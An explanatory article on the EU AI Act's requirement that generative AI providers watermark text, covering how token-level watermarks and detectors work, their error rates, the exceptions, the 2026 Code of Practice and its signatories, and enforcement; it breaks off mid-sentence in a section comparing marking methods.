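# The EU rule that AI companies must watermark AI-generated content

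## What the EU requires and what happened in October 2026

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer generative AI to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce. The mark must be machine-readable, which means software must be able to detect it even if people cannot. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026.

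In October 2026, *AI Watermarking* (Ofgang, 2026), an article in the education magazine Tech & Learning, told teachers that "a new European Union ruling" was forcing the large AI companies to use watermarks. The requirement comes from the AI Act, which the article goes on to name, and not from a ruling, which is a decision by a court or an authority in a particular case. A search of that month's news found no such decision from an EU court or from the European Commission, the EU's executive. In August, Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) had made a similar mistake by calling the rule an "EU guideline". The Commission did approve the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, but these explain how to read the Act, which contains the obligation itself.

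That obligation falls on providers. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name. The definition has no minimum size, so a start-up or even a single person can be a provider. Nor does it matter where the provider is based, as long as people in the EU use the system's output. (Deployers, who use AI systems in their professional work, have a separate duty to label certain content with a notice that people can see or hear.)

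The Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content, but not specifically with a watermark. Adobe Experience League's *The AI watermark paradox* points out that providers can use several techniques, including watermarks, metadata and logs of what a system has generated. A voluntary Code of Practice describes methods that the Commission accepts as adequate.

The main development in October was OpenAI's plan to watermark text, announced on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which gave the AI Act as the reason. Rijo (2026) described the plan the next day in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Over the following weeks, OpenAI would add an invisible watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. It would also let software developers anywhere switch the watermark on for some models. Only approved researchers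 and expert organisations would be able to use the detector.

Teachers took an interest because students hand in text written by ChatGPT and its rivals, and a watermark seemed to offer firmer evidence than a guess based on style. Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, suggested that the use of ChatGPT for assignments might be ending. In December, Gábor (2026), in *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek*, asked on the Hungarian news site Index whether students who use AI should be afraid.

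The main dates are as follows.

- 2024: The EU adopts the AI Act. It enters into force in August, though, as OpenAI's *A primer on the EU AI Act* noted at the time, much of the detail still had to come from later guidance.
- 10 June 2026: The final Code of Practice on marking and labelling appears.
- 27 July 2026: An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force. Under it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, systems that were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December to comply with the marking duty.
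- 2 August 2026: The marking duty begins to apply. New systems must comply from this day.
- 10 August 2026: Anthropic discloses in a help article that it will watermark text from its Claude models, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) reports it the next day. A longer explanation, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), follows on 14 August.
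- 5 October 2026: OpenAI announces its watermark for ChatGPT.
- 2 December 2026: The transition period for older systems ends. On the same day Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that the companies are still struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools.

### How a secret key leaves a pattern in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a random number then determines which one it writes. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and…", the next word could easily be "grey" or "overcast" but will hardly ever be "sugary". The table below gives invented probabilities for four candidates; its last column is used later.

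| Next token | Probability | Mark from the key |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 0 |
| overcast | 25% | 1 |
| windy | 12.5% | 1 |
| damp | 12.5% | 0 |

Entropy measures how much choice the model has at such a step. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

The entropy for the four candidates in the table is 1.75 bits. The maximum for four candidates is 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. A prompt such as "2 + 2 =" leaves almost no choice. If the model gives "4" a probability of 99% and a single alternative the remaining 1%, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits.

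A text watermark uses the steps where the model can choose between several tokens. Normally, a random number from an arbitrary source picks the token, and nobody can reconstruct that number afterwards. With a watermark, the provider derives the number from the few preceding tokens and a secret key, a long number that only the provider knows. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, a calculation turns the key and those tokens into a seed, which gives each candidate token a score that looks random. The sampling procedure then favors candidates with good scores.

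In a simplified version, each word's score is either 0 or 1. Suppose that after the words "cold and", the key gives "overcast" and "windy" a 1, as in the table. The model will then pick those two somewhat more often than their probabilities alone would suggest. After a different run of words, the same key assigns new scores, and "grey" may get a 1. These effects even out over many sentences, so the watermark does not give the model a lasting preference for "overcast" over "grey", as Anthropic stresses. It also does not make the model choose a word that was not already a candidate, such as "nubilous".

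To test a text, the key holder recomputes each token's score and counts the 1s. Text written without the key scores a 1 on about half its tokens by chance. Suppose watermarked text scores a 1 on 60% of its tokens. That same bias is stronger evidence in a longer passage. In 25 tokens, 60% is 15, and chance produces 15 or more about one time in five, so the count is weak evidence of a watermark. In 200 tokens, it is 120 where chance would give about 100, and an excess that large arises by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. In 400 tokens, it is 240 where chance would give about 200, and an excess that large arises by chance about 4 times in 100,000.

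Low entropy weakens the watermark. Where only one token fits, the model writes it whatever its score, so these tokens show a 1 only half the time even in watermarked text, which dilutes the pattern. Anthropic therefore expects a sparser watermark in factual passages and computer code. It expects the same in text that Claude has only proofread, because nearly all the words are still the human writer's. Editing also weakens the pattern. A replaced word loses its link to the key, and the scores of the next few words change too, because each score depends on the tokens before it.

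### Watermarks, metadata and style-based detectors

Companies can also mark AI-generated files with provenance metadata. The usual format is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group behind the standard. A program that creates an image attaches a small record to the file, stating where the image came from and how it was made or edited, and signs the record cryptographically so that others can verify who issued it. This doesn't change the image itself. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, the record can be lost when someone uploads, downloads, resizes or screenshots the image, or changes its file format. This is why OpenAI also puts an invisible watermark into its images.

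The weakness is worse for text, because people often copy words from one file to another, and a record attached to the first file isn't copied with them. A watermark is in the choice of words, so it is copied too. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes using both methods, with watermarks in the text that Claude writes and C2PA records on supported files. A student who pastes a Claude answer into a university's submission form would therefore copy the watermark but not any file metadata.

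Style-based detectors, such as Pangram, estimate from a text's wording whether an AI wrote it, without needing a watermark. They look for habits of phrasing, such as AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly", which Anthropic mentions. They need no cooperation from providers and can in principle recognise text from any model, including models whose output has no watermark. But the result is a guess based on resemblance, and a person may write in the same style.

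A watermark detector checks for a pattern that a human writer could produce only by chance, and the probability of that can be calculated, as in the example above. But Claude's key can show only whether Claude was probably involved in a text. It cannot detect ChatGPT's watermark, which uses a different key and method. So a negative result does not show that a human wrote the text. The text may come from another company's model, or it may be too short or too heavily edited for the pattern to be detected.

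### False positive rate and detection rate

Both kinds of detector make errors, and two figures describe how often. The false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked texts that the detector wrongly flags. The detection rate is the share of watermarked texts that it correctly flags. (For a style-based detector, read "human-written" and "AI-written" in place of "unwatermarked" and "watermarked".)

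There is a trade-off between the two rates because both depend on how strong the pattern must be before the detector flags a passage. In the simplified scheme, if the detector flags every 200-token passage with at least 117 tokens that score a 1, it will wrongly flag about 1% of unwatermarked passages and catch roughly 70% of watermarked ones. With a lower threshold, it would catch more watermarked passages but also wrongly flag more text by innocent writers. For 400-token passages, a threshold of 224 keeps the false positive rate near 1% and catches about 95% of watermarked passages. OpenAI's published results for psychology texts are similar. Rijo reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages, which are around 150 words long, and in about 95% of 400-token passages.

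A teacher can't judge how far to trust a particular flag from the detection rate and false positive rate alone, because the answer also depends on how many of the texts are watermarked. Suppose a university checks 1,000 short essays, 100 of them watermarked, using a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 80 of the watermarked essays and 9 of the other 900, so about one in ten of its flags is wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays are watermarked, the same detector flags 8 of them and about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

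## Article 50 of the AI Act: who must mark what, and by when

How many student essays carry a watermark depends partly on what the law makes providers mark. Article 50 of the AI Act contains four transparency duties. Two of them concern written text: the provider's duty to mark it, in paragraph 2, and the deployer's duty to label some of it, in paragraph 4. Paragraph 5 governs how and when the information must reach people. (The other two duties are to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data.)

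The Act sets out these duties in a few sentences, so most of the detail comes from the European Commission's guidelines. The final 50-page version, dated 20 July 2026, replaced a draft from May. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use it as their main reference. In July the European Commission (2026) postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, lists them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

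### Which outputs need a mark

Article 50(2) applies only to AI systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text. The European Commission defines text as characters or numbers in a sequence that people can read and understand. Text that is only partly AI-generated still counts as synthetic, such as a report half written by a person and half by a chatbot. The duty also extends to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as managing someone's correspondence. Anything they produce for people to read must be marked, but their intermediate reasoning need not be.

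The marking duty does not cover some outputs, either because people are not meant to read them or because a mark would do little to prevent deception. The European Commission lists very short outputs, such as single words and image captions; messages sent only between machines; and working material for a film or game, though not the finished product. The duty also does not cover systems that only select or rank existing content, such as those that compile playlists.

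The list also includes source code and its comments. A computer science student can therefore hand in an AI-written program that lawfully carries no mark, while an AI-written essay about the same program should have one. This makes little practical difference, since a watermark in code would be sparse anyway.

### Marking and detection

Providers must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make sure that others can detect it as AI-generated. A visible notice may accompany the machine-readable mark but cannot replace it.

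The European Commission accepts a single marking technique if it is good enough, or a combination, although the Code asks for more than one layer. Besides watermarks, metadata and logs, a provider might use fingerprints, which are compact signatures that it stores and later compares with a text. It can apply the mark inside the model, while the text is written, or afterwards. It can also use another company's technique, such as its model supplier's, but it remains responsible for the result.

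The mark indicates that AI generated a text, not who requested it. The European Commission cites EU data protection law in advising providers not to process information about the content's creator for marking purposes. A teacher using a detector that follows this advice might learn that a chatbot wrote a passage, but should not be able to learn from it which student's account produced the passage.

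For text, the detection requirement is more demanding than the marking requirement. On the European Commission's reading, a provider breaks the law if it marks every output but gives nobody the means to find the mark. Detection must be available to people who may come across the content, which would seem to include a teacher reading an essay, and the result must be understandable to a person. The guidelines also name researchers, journalists, civil society groups and online platforms among those who should benefit.

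Ideally, anyone could run a standard detector on their own device, without sending the text to the provider. No standard detector for watermarks exists yet. Until one does, the European Commission allows providers to rely on their own detectors, as long as these work with other providers' detectors. OpenAI plans to give only approved researchers and expert organisations access to its detector, which seems to conflict with this part of the guidelines.

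Article 50(5) requires providers to give people the information clearly, at the latest when they first encounter the content. The European Commission interprets the information as the detector's result, and the relevant moment as when somebody opens the detector to check a text. Under this interpretation, readers need not see a notice when they open a marked text, so those who don't check it learn nothing from the mark.

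### Four tests, as far as technically feasible

The Act requires marking and detection techniques to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". The European Commission explains each of these words by what the techniques can do together.

- **Effective:** it finds the provider's marks and lets people distinguish the system's output from other content.
- **Reliable:** it does this accurately under normal conditions and across the range of content that the system produces. A detector that worked on long essays but usually missed short factual answers would do poorly here.
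- **Robust:** it still works after common changes and deliberate attacks, for instance when a student replaces words to get rid of a watermark.
- **Interoperable:** people can detect AI-generated content across different systems, whichever technique each provider uses. Text watermarks are a long way from this, because each provider's detector looks for a pattern made with its own key.

The guidelines set no numerical thresholds for these tests, such as a minimum detection rate, a maximum false positive rate or a minimum number of word changes by a student that the watermark must survive.

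Providers also have to meet the four tests only as far as is technically feasible. To judge feasibility, authorities must consider the limitations of each type of content, the costs and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission takes the state of the art to mean established good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. A provider does not have to use a technique that nobody has yet developed or brought to market, but it must keep updating its methods as the field advances.

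This qualifier matters a great deal for text. A one-sentence factual answer from a chatbot leaves little room for a watermark, so the provider can fairly argue that no available method would do much better. It would find it harder to defend leaving long essays without a watermark, since several companies have shown that they can add one. A start-up also cannot argue that it has too few engineers, because the European Commission treats feasibility as an objective matter, independent of a particular company's resources.

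Cost can justify simpler marking where a mark would bring little benefit. For example, the European Commission says simple metadata is enough for a car's navigation system if the output cannot leave the vehicle. Some business software needs no marks, but only if its output is strictly technical, a limited group of professionals will see it, and nobody is meant to share it outside the company. Providers may also leave out the mark in fleeting content, such as scenes a video game generates during play, if marking is not feasible and the player knows AI is involved.

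### Proofreading, translation and rewriting

Article 50(2) has three exceptions to the marking requirement. One covers AI systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. The other two matter more to ordinary users. They apply to the extent that a system only assists with standard editing, or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

The European Commission says standard editing means preparing existing content for publication or distribution. This includes correcting grammar and spelling and light polishing, but not changes that materially affect the text's meaning, style or intent. In the Commission's examples, summaries need a mark, and so do paraphrases that alter style, structure and meaning beyond minor corrections.

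Translation is exempt, apparently because the meaning still comes from the original, even though the AI chooses every word of the translated text. This leaves a gap that students could use. Suppose a student has a chatbot write an essay in English and then uses a separate tool to translate it into Hungarian. The chatbot's provider must mark the English essay, but the translation replaces all the words that carried the watermark, and the translation tool's provider need not add a new one.

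The exceptions apply to particular uses, not to whole products. If a chatbot can both correct a text and write one, its provider may leave the mark out of corrected text but must mark newly written text. Distinguishing the two is difficult when a user asks a chatbot to "fix" a paragraph and the chatbot rewrites half of it, so marking everything is simpler. Anthropic goes further than the law requires, since text that Claude has only proofread can also carry a faint watermark.

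### What deployers must label

Article 50(4) requires deployers, such as newspapers, to disclose that certain content is AI-generated in a way that people can notice without special software. The European Commission says deployers cannot rely on the provider's mark to do this, because readers cannot see it.

Part of the duty concerns deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and could falsely appear authentic. The European Commission interprets this to include a realistic person who does not exist. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not count, since hardly anyone would think it was real. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer can disclose it in a way that does not spoil the work.

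Text cannot be a deepfake under the Act, but deployers must label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The European Commission counts text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. Matters of public interest include politics, health, the environment, science and many other subjects that merit public debate. Such text includes a weather service's storm warning on social media, for example, but not a fantasy novel.

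No label is necessary if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission expects a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling, approving an article without examining it, or having another AI review it is not enough. The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to change the substance of the text after the editor has approved it. Readers must also be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

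Where a label is necessary, Article 50(5) requires it to be clear and to appear by the time a reader first encounters the content, for example at the start of an article. The European Commission does not accept a line in the terms of use or a notice behind several menus. Deployers must also follow the accessibility laws that already apply to them, so that people with disabilities can perceive the label.

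Most schoolwork falls outside the labelling duty. The European Commission cites students using AI to write homework as an example of personal, non-professional use, and the Act places no duties on such users. A teacher who drafts feedback with a chatbot is acting professionally, but the feedback is private correspondence rather than published text, so it needs no label. A university research centre that posts AI-assisted articles on a public blog would have to label them or have someone properly review them and take responsibility for them. Schools can still set stricter rules.

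### Five texts under the rules

The two duties can apply together or separately. In the examples below, a new chatbot or translation tool produced the text in the EU, so no transition period applies. Both news articles are about a town council's decision.

| Text | Must the provider mark it? | Must the deployer label it? |
|---|---|---|
| An essay that a chatbot writes for a student | Yes | No |
| An email that a chatbot proofreads | No | No |
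| A machine translation of a private letter | No | No |
| An AI-written news article that an editor has checked | Yes | No |
| An AI-written news article that nobody has checked | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot's provider must mark the essay because the chatbot generated new text. This duty applies whatever the student does with the essay, even though the student has no duty to label it.

The email needs no mark because the chatbot only corrected its grammar and spelling, and no label because the writer sends it privately. If the writer had asked for a more persuasive version and the chatbot had changed the style and argument, the provider would have to mark it, but it still wouldn't need a label.

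Whether an AI translation needs a label depends on how it is used. A translated private letter needs neither a mark nor a label. The European Commission lists a published translation of an article among the texts that are exempt from the labelling duty because a person has reviewed them. This implies that a newspaper would have to label an unreviewed AI translation of an article about the town council, even though the translation tool's provider did not have to mark it.

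The checked news article needs a mark but no label if the editor examined its substance and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. A detector could therefore find a watermark in an article whose publisher has fully complied with the law. The watermark would indicate that an AI system was probably involved in the writing, but not whether an editor had checked the facts.

The AI provider must mark the text of the unchecked article, and the newspaper must label the article. The provider's mark does not excuse the newspaper from this duty.

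### The transition period for older systems

Under the original AI Act, every generative system, including those already in use, had to comply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed this. The EU's legislators signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the marking duty began.

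A new fourth paragraph in Article 111 of the AI Act gives providers whose systems are already on the market a four-month grace period, until 2 December 2026, to comply. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that this should give providers time to adapt without disrupting the market.

The delay applied only to marking and detection, not to the other transparency duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A chatbot from 2025 could lawfully produce unmarked essays in October 2026, but its provider already had to ensure that users knew they were talking to an AI. Newspapers had to follow the labelling rules from August 2026.

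The new paragraph does not make clear whether an old chatbot with a new model still counted as an old system during the four months. Companies often replace the model behind a chatbot while keeping the product's name. Under the separate transition rule for high-risk AI systems, older products lose their protection if their design changes significantly, but the paragraph on marking has no such condition. This uncertainty has mattered little for new output since 2 December, though it could still affect a dispute about text from the autumn.

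According to the European Commission, providers do not have to mark content that their systems generated before 2 August 2026. However, if an AI wrote text on a matter of public interest before that date and a publisher releases it afterwards, the text needs a label unless the editorial exception applies. The dates make a missing mark in an essay from autumn 2026 especially weak evidence that a student wrote it.

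### Companies outside the EU and open-weight models

The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes providers in "a third country", so OpenAI and Anthropic have the same duty as a European company. If a provider does not offer its system in the EU, the European Commission does not think that incidental or unforeseeable use of the system's output there should be enough by itself to make the Act apply.

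The European Commission similarly does not consider deployers outside the EU bound by the labelling duty if their content reaches Europeans only through channels they could neither foresee nor control. But an American company that runs an advertisement in the EU with a deepfake of a celebrity must label the deepfake.

Open-weight models are harder to cover. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so others can download the model and run it on their own computers. The AI Act exempts much free and open-source AI from its rules, but not from Article 50. Someone who releases a complete open-source chatbot in the EU must therefore make sure it marks its text.

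Article 50(2) applies to AI systems, and a model alone is not a system. The European Commission encourages developers who publish only a model to build in marking, but does not treat this as a legal duty. The duty falls on whoever turns the model into a product. If a company in Prague downloads a Chinese model, builds a homework helper on it and offers it under its own name, the Prague company is the provider and must mark the text it generates.

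A student with a powerful enough computer can avoid such products by running the downloaded model at home. The developer then had no duty to build in a watermark, and no company runs the model for the student. Even if the developer did build one in, the student may be able to switch it off, because the student controls the whole program. This is probably the largest gap in the rule, at least for people with some technical skill.

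### Who enforces the rules

Which authority supervises an AI system depends on who made it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. There are some exceptions, including AI in certain regulated products. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the same rule applies if the model and the system come from different companies in one corporate group. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under a separate EU law.

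National market surveillance authorities, which each member state appoints to check products, supervise most other providers. The Prague company with its homework helper would answer to the Czech authority. National authorities also supervise most deployers, so a Spanish newspaper that fails to label an article would normally answer to the Spanish authority rather than the AI Office. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for the EU's own institutions.

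Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. If the complaint concerns a system the AI Office supervises, the national authority cannot take over the case but can ask the Office to look into it. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why.

The AI Office can demand information and access to AI systems, inspect a company's premises in the EU and question staff. Before it finds a company in breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings. If a company offers commitments to fix the problem, the Office may make them binding instead of proceeding further. A company that ignores an order can be charged an additional amount for each day of delay, up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, and companies can challenge fines before the Court of Justice.

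The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. The European Parliament and Council extended this rule to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category. Fines for EU institutions can reach €750,000.

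The Chinese technology news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网科技, 2026) corrected earlier coverage in Chinese that had put the maximum fine for missing marks at 7% of turnover, a percentage that applies to the Act's outright prohibitions. The confusion is understandable because a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, the same day the transition period for marking ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

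These are maximum amounts, and authorities must consider how serious a violation was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated. Following the Code can count in a company's favour, but it does not create a legal presumption that the company complies with the Act. The European Commission expects companies that have not signed the Code to explain how their own methods meet the requirements, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

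A brief search of the news up to early December 2026 found no investigation or fine over missing marks. The closest step to enforcement was in Poland, where a national AI office began work on 28 October with powers to inspect companies, order changes and impose fines, according to 凤凰网科技, which described it as the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. The Polish office has no direct authority over how ChatGPT or Claude marks text, because that authority belongs to the EU's AI Office. Common technical standards for marking and detection were still being prepared at the time, so regulators had no agreed standard for judging whether a watermark was too weak.

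## The Code of Practice on marking and labelling

Until those standards are ready, the Code is the most detailed description of adequate marking. Independent experts wrote it with the AI Office's support. Signing is voluntary, but the Code has come to shape the binding duty because the Act gives so little detail on how to meet it. A company that signs can rely on the Code's measures to show that it complies.

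The Code is probably also why Anthropic and OpenAI both turned to text watermarks in 2026. The Act does not require a particular marking technique, but both companies signed the Code, which commits signatories to watermarking all but very short texts.

### How the drafts changed

Drafting began in September 2025. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, more than 187 participants contributed, including companies, academics, civil society groups and rightsholders. The AI Office appointed six independent experts to lead the work. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the working group on providers, and Anja Bechmann chaired the one on deployers.

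The experts published a first draft on 17 December 2025. They proposed several layers of marking because they considered no single technique good enough, as the law firm Cooley explained in *EU AI Act* (2025). A summary on the legal news site Mondaq, which appears to describe this draft, says that providers could instead keep fingerprints or logs of their output if neither metadata nor a watermark was reliable for content such as text.

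The second draft, of 5 March 2026, was shorter and more flexible. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) describes two layers of marking, secured metadata and a watermark, with fingerprints and logs now optional. In the part for deployers, the experts dropped a scheme for distinguishing AI-generated from AI-assisted content. The news service Agence Europe reported the changes under the headline *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* (2026). In the draft, which the European Commission (2026) released for comment, the experts asked for more technical advice on marking, detection and interoperability.

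The final version, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), came out on 10 June. It reversed the earlier fallback for plain text. A text watermark is now enough by itself, even if it is less reliable than an image watermark, and logs and fingerprints can only supplement it.

### What a signature is worth in law

On 8 July 2026 the European Commission issued an opinion that the Code adequately covers the marking and labelling duties, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day, according to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a briefing by the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão. The Commission could go further and adopt an implementing act, a binding measure that would give the Code general validity throughout the EU. A search up to early December found no such act.

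Companies had signed the Code on condition that the July opinion was positive. Without a positive opinion, following the Code would have carried less weight as a way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

Approval of the Code did not create a presumption of compliance that an authority would have to disprove, as some commentators had expected. The Code describes adherence as "not conclusive evidence" of compliance, and the law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that authorities can still investigate signatories. Signatories do gain predictability, because the European Commission has said that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code.

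Companies that have not signed the Code may have to carry out a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with those in the Code. Signatories must commit to the whole section for providers, the whole section for deployers, or both. They can withdraw later, but then lose the benefits of signing.

The Code is described as voluntary, and the European Commission maintains that it adds no obligations to the Act. But Bontcheva and colleagues use "will" for measures that a signatory must meet to comply with Article 50 of the Act, including a free detector, which the Act never mentions. These positions are consistent only if a free detector is one way of making content "detectable", as the Act requires, and a company may prove that another way works too.

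### Two layers for files, one for plain text

Output that can carry metadata, such as images, audio, video, PDFs and Word documents, needs both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text in a chat window needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. If a student downloads a chatbot's essay as a Word document, the file should contain both signed metadata and a watermark.

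The Code does not name a metadata format. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, interprets the relevant measures as referring to C2PA and a related standard.

Texts of fewer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, need no watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this limit because current techniques achieve at least basic reliability from that length, and they expect the limit to fall as methods improve. A student could avoid the watermark by requesting an essay in pieces below the limit, but only if the provider left short replies unmarked. If the provider watermarked everything, the pieces would still form a detectable pattern when joined.

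Providers may use a different technique, or only one where the Code asks for two, if they can prove to the authorities that it performs at least as well. Because no recognised benchmarks exist yet, they can rely on their own documented tests.

Signatories must also tell users, in their terms of use or documentation, not to deliberately remove or tamper with metadata. This required ban does not mention watermarks, so a student who strips the C2PA record from a file may be breaking the chatbot's terms, but the Code does not require the provider to prohibit rewording a text to weaken its watermark. Signatories also promise not to offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to get around metadata or watermarks. This promise does not seem to cover ordinary paraphrasing tools, which have another purpose.

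### A free detector, with an exception for text

Signatories must offer a free detector for every marking technique they use. It can be a downloadable program, an online service or a public specification that others can use to build their own. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very heavy use of an expensive detector, but schools, researchers, journalists and some other groups always get free, unlimited access.

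If the general public may see the content, the public must normally be able to use the detector. But for watermarks in plain text, a provider may restrict access to "verified expert" users to the extent that the results are less reliable and could mislead people. This exception makes OpenAI's plan for a restricted detector easier to defend than it looks under the guidelines alone.

Signatories must still give access to expert users with a legitimate need. Bontcheva and colleagues include educational organisations among these users, along with media, fact-checkers and civil society groups. Under this wording, a university should be able to get access if it accepts reasonable safeguards, but a teacher who applies alone has a weaker case. The restriction is meant to last only until better text detectors become established.

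Several smaller requirements would matter to a school that checks students' work. The provider must delete a submitted text immediately after the check and may not use it for unrelated purposes, such as training a model. Where feasible, the result must show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. On request, the provider must supply a digitally signed copy of the result that includes the time of the check and a hash (a short code calculated from the submitted text). If a student later disputed the result, both sides could use the hash to confirm which version of the essay the school tested.

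A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still recognises older marks. If it closes down without a replacement, it must hand the detector to the authorities. Otherwise, a watermark could become useless once the company holding the key disappeared.

### Tests without a pass mark

Signatories must test their marking and detection before they release a system and regularly afterwards. They must measure error rates on content of different lengths and subjects, including content without their mark, to detect false positives.

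Providers must then repeat the measurements after common changes to the content. For text, these include swapping words, inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing, translating the text into another language and back, replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, and printing and scanning a page. Providers must also consider deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it onto other content to misrepresent where that content came from.

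Like the guidelines, the Code sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false positive rate. Two providers could both follow it even if one's watermark survived paraphrasing far better than the other's. Providers may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and outside experts may take part in the testing. The Code does not clearly require providers to publish their error rates, although authorities can ask for documentation and for access to the detector.

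### Interoperable detection by 2 February 2027

A teacher who suspects that a student used AI usually doesn't know which chatbot the student used. With separate detectors, the teacher would have to try one after another. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore require signatories to connect their watermark detectors by 2 February 2027, in at least one of these ways:

- **A standard access method:** a shared program sends the text to the relevant detectors and interprets their answers.
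- **A public signpost:** a second mark, which anyone can read, shows which provider's detector to use.
- **A shared detector:** several signatories run one together and let any other signatory join.
- **Another solution** that works comparably well.

Checking a text with more detectors increases the risk of a false accusation. Suppose a program sends every essay to ten detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one flags an unwatermarked essay is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. Using a stricter threshold for each detector would reduce this chance, but the program would then miss more watermarked essays. A signpost avoids the problem by pointing to a single detector, but a mark that anyone can read may be easier to find and remove.

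### The section for deployers

The second section of the Code deals with visible labels. Deployers can use a free EU icon or an equivalent label built around the capital letters "AI". Readers must be able to see the label without clicking on anything. For audio, a short spoken notice at the beginning can serve as the label. The label marks content as artificial, but Bontcheva and colleagues stress that it does not indicate whether the content is trustworthy.

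### Who has signed

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026. The European Commission's (2026) list, updated on 18 November, contains 266 signatories. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers, which includes the detector commitment, and 219 signed the section for deployers, so 56 signed both.

Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section for providers. Amazon, Apple, Adobe, DeepSeek, ElevenLabs, Midjourney and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, are not listed as signatories. The Act's marking duty still applies to any of them that offers generative AI in the EU, but they have not promised a free detector or accepted the February deadline. A teacher may therefore have more trouble checking an essay from Grok or DeepSeek than one from ChatGPT.

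Not all 103 signatories are AI developers. Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council signed the providers' section, which is also open to companies that only make marking or detection tools. About half of the organisations that had signed by July were small or recently founded companies.

### A comparison of five ways to mark or detect text

The experts could draw on *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a study that the European Commission had commissioned from Giovanni Puccetti, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council. The study compared five approaches: watermarks, metadata, style-based detectors, logging and structural marking. With logging, the provider stores everything its model writes and later searches the store for a similar text. Structural marking alters the model's weights so that the model itself produces a detectable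 signal.

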